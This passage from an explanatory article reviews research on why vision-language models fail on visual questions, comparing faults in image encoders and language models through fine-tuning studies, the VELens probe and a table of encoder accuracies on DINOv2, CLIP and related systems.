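To find where the complete model loses the information, Fu and colleagues next applied the same feature comparisons to the vectors inside the projector and the language model. Accuracy generally held up until the last layer, where it fell on some tasks. They also tried to improve the prompt by using 1,000 examples of each task to train up to ten extra vectors placed before the question, but this raised accuracy only slightly.

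They then fine-tuned the encoder, the projector and the language model separately on 5,000 examples per task, with 16.7 million adjustable parameters each time. Fine-tuning the language model gave the largest improvement on most tasks. It also made the model's choice of letters more balanced, which the researchers measured with the total variation distance. If $p_k$ is the share of the model's answers that are letter k and $q_k$ is the share of correct answers, the distance is

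$$\text{TV}=\frac12\sum_k|p_k-q_k|$$

If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, but the model answers A 70% of the time and each of the others 10%, the distance between the two distributions is 0.45. On matching points between views, the distance was 0.494 before fine-tuning, 0.500 after fine-tuning the encoder, 0.364 after fine-tuning the projector and 0.121 after fine-tuning the language model.

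This is good evidence that the language model was the main obstacle on these tasks, but it isn't conclusive, because retraining one part can also compensate for a fault in another. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three models with CLIP encoders and blocked some of the attention that lets each image patch take in information from the rest of the picture. The language model could largely make up for this by combining the patches itself. This works only if the patches together still contain the necessary details.

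Fu and colleagues found the same kind of drop in Qwen-VL, Phi-3-V and InternVL, whose makers trained the image encoders for use in those systems. The drop is therefore not limited to the main set-up, where the language model also stayed frozen while the projector trained and so might be expected to use images badly. *Response Wide Shut?* (Chandhok, Fan and colleagues, 2025) similarly compares the final answer with what simple classifiers can read from the encoder, the projector and the language model's output.

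The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers chose different test material. Tong and colleagues selected pictures that CLIP barely distinguishes, which makes encoder faults easy to find. Language-model faults are easy to find in the tasks Fu and colleagues selected, because encoders can solve those tasks on their own. Neither selection shows how common each fault is on ordinary questions.

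### How often the model has the evidence but doesn't use it

*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) examines wrong answers to questions about the colour, material or shape of an object. For each one, it tests whether the model's internal vectors for the picture already contained evidence for the right answer. The study used more than 6,000 photographs and two open models, LLaVA-1.6-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

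VELens passes the vector for each image patch through the part of the language model that normally chooses the next word, which ranks every word in the vocabulary. The patch's score is the share of competing words that rank below the correct one. For example, if the correct word is "yellow" and it ranks 40th, while "green" ranks 25th, "red" 300th and "blue" 900th, "yellow" ranks above two of its three competitors and scores 0.67. VELens combines the scores from all the layers to determine whether there is enough evidence for both the object and its attribute. The picture comes before the question in these models, so the question's wording can't affect the patch vectors.

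VELens found the evidence in 84.4% of LLaVA's errors and 70.0% of Qwen's. It can be wrong, however, so Veikherman and colleagues also derived a lower bound. Let μ be the share of errors in which the evidence is present and n the share in which VELens finds none. Suppose that, when the evidence really is absent, VELens finds none at least a fraction q of the time. Then n must be at least (1 − μ)q, which gives

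$$\mu\ge 1-\frac{n}{q}$$

Nobody can observe q directly, because that would require knowing when the evidence is absent. The researchers estimate it by making the relevant object harder to see, for instance by blurring or partly covering it, and counting how often VELens then finds nothing. The bounds are 77.5% for LLaVA and 61.0% for Qwen. Putting the overall figures directly into the formula gives q values of about 69% and 77%.

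The bound depends heavily on this estimate. If q were really 30% for LLaVA, the bound would drop from 77.5% to 48%. This could happen if VELens picked up misleading cues in the original pictures that blurring removes, such as a colour that usually goes with the object.

Increasing the model's attention to the object adds some support. This intervention corrected twice as large a share of the errors where VELens had found evidence as of those where it had not. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) also improved accuracy without retraining, by highlighting the regions that the deeper layers already attended to. The method worked across the LLaVA, Qwen, Gemma and InternVL families.

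These results show that better use of existing features could prevent many errors, at least on everyday photographs and for attributes with common names. They are much weaker evidence about unfamiliar images. Contrastive training does little to make CLIP represent a feature of a tissue slide that no caption mentions, and a language model can't use visual information that the encoder has left out.

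Names also seem to matter in the language model. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that multimodal models do much better on things they can name than on things they can't, even when the internal features contain enough information in both cases. The paper suggests that the models convert a picture into words and then compare the words. Teaching them made-up names for new shapes closed much of the gap. A visual detail with no common name may therefore be doubly hard for these models, because captions seldom describe it and the language model has no word for it.

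### Encoders trained without captions

Since captions leave out so much, an encoder trained without them might keep more. In Fu and colleagues' comparison, all four encoders were of similar size, but their training data differed. DINOv2 beat CLIP on five of the six tasks. So did the amount of labelled data matter? Apparently not much, because a Vision Transformer trained on ImageNet labels, with a tiny fraction of CLIP's images, beat CLIP on four:

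| Task | DINOv2 | ImageNet labels | CLIP | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same point in another view | 81.9% | 71.9% | 53.2% | 63.2% |
| Same part of a different object | 53.6% | 42.8% | 38.4% | 39.1% |
| Part with the same function | 41.1% | 38.0% | 29.5% | 24.8% |
| Nearer of two objects | 88.7% | 87.0% | 85.2% | 84.0% |
| Odd one out among 3D objects | 59.8% | 48.2% | 50.3% | 58.7% |
| Matching art style | 67.5% | 74.4% | 76.1% | 74.4% |

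CLIP's weakness at matching points is thus unlikely to come from too few training images. Its loss compares whole images with whole captions and doesn't directly train the encoder to give matching patches similar features. CLIP does best on art style, which captions often mention. But the ImageNet model scores within two points of CLIP on this task, so captions aren't necessary for it either.

None of these tasks measures accuracy on a domain missing from pre-training. The closest evidence comes from Teterwak and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, in which DINOv2 and OpenAI's CLIP scored about the same. DINOv2 is better at locating and matching parts of a picture, but there is no comparable evidence that it works better on unfamiliar styles. Replacing CLIP with DINOv2, which is trained without captions, lowered LLaVA's instruction-following score from 81.8 to 68.5, perhaps because CLIP's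 features were already closer to language.

SigLIP 2 did well among caption-trained encoders in the 2026 audit by Jia and colleagues, but the audit's question-answering tests compare complete systems. The CLIP entries used an older and much simpler text network, while the SigLIP entries were PaliGemma 2 models, which include the Gemma 2 language model, so some of SigLIP's lead could come from Gemma 2. The image-segmentation tests also used different decoders for the two families. The zero-shot classification results are better evidence about the encoders, though they don't explain SigLIP 2's lead.

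The audit also suggests that the language model affects robustness. Versions of BLIP-2 with a FLAN-T5 language model did better than versions with OPT on pictures containing misleading text and on the generated animal pictures. BLIP-2 keeps its image encoder frozen, so the language model is a likely cause. However, only one model, an OPT version, received worked examples with each question, so the conditions were not quite equal.

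### Systems with undisclosed training data

Outsiders can usually see only a commercial model's answers. GPT-5's score on MMVP could reflect a better image encoder or a language model that makes better use of the same features. The developers might also have trained on more pictures of dogs facing left and right, or on MMVP itself. Its questions have been public since 2024, and its pictures come from two public collections. All of these explanations fit the same score, but they lead to different predictions about new pictures.

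Testers can rule out copies in the training data by taking new photographs or making new drawings. For example, they could photograph the same toy dog facing both ways, in front of several backgrounds, and ask the model which way it faces. High accuracy would show that the model had not memorised the answers. It wouldn't show how the model learned the skill, because its training data might include thousands of similar images.

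Open weights let researchers read the encoder's features directly, swap the language model or search for evidence behind a wrong answer (Fu et al.; Veikherman et al.). These tests can locate a fault in the finished system, but they can't identify its cause in the training data. If an encoder confuses two kinds of tissue, researchers can't tell from the weights alone whether the training set lacked slides of those tissues, paired them with useless captions or contained plenty of good examples that the network failed to learn from.

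Developers could narrow this down without publishing every image. They could release counts of how often each concept and style appears, let outsiders search for near-copies of test images, or report results from a smaller model trained with one kind of image removed. The last option would give the best evidence of cause, since counts and searches only show correlations with errors.
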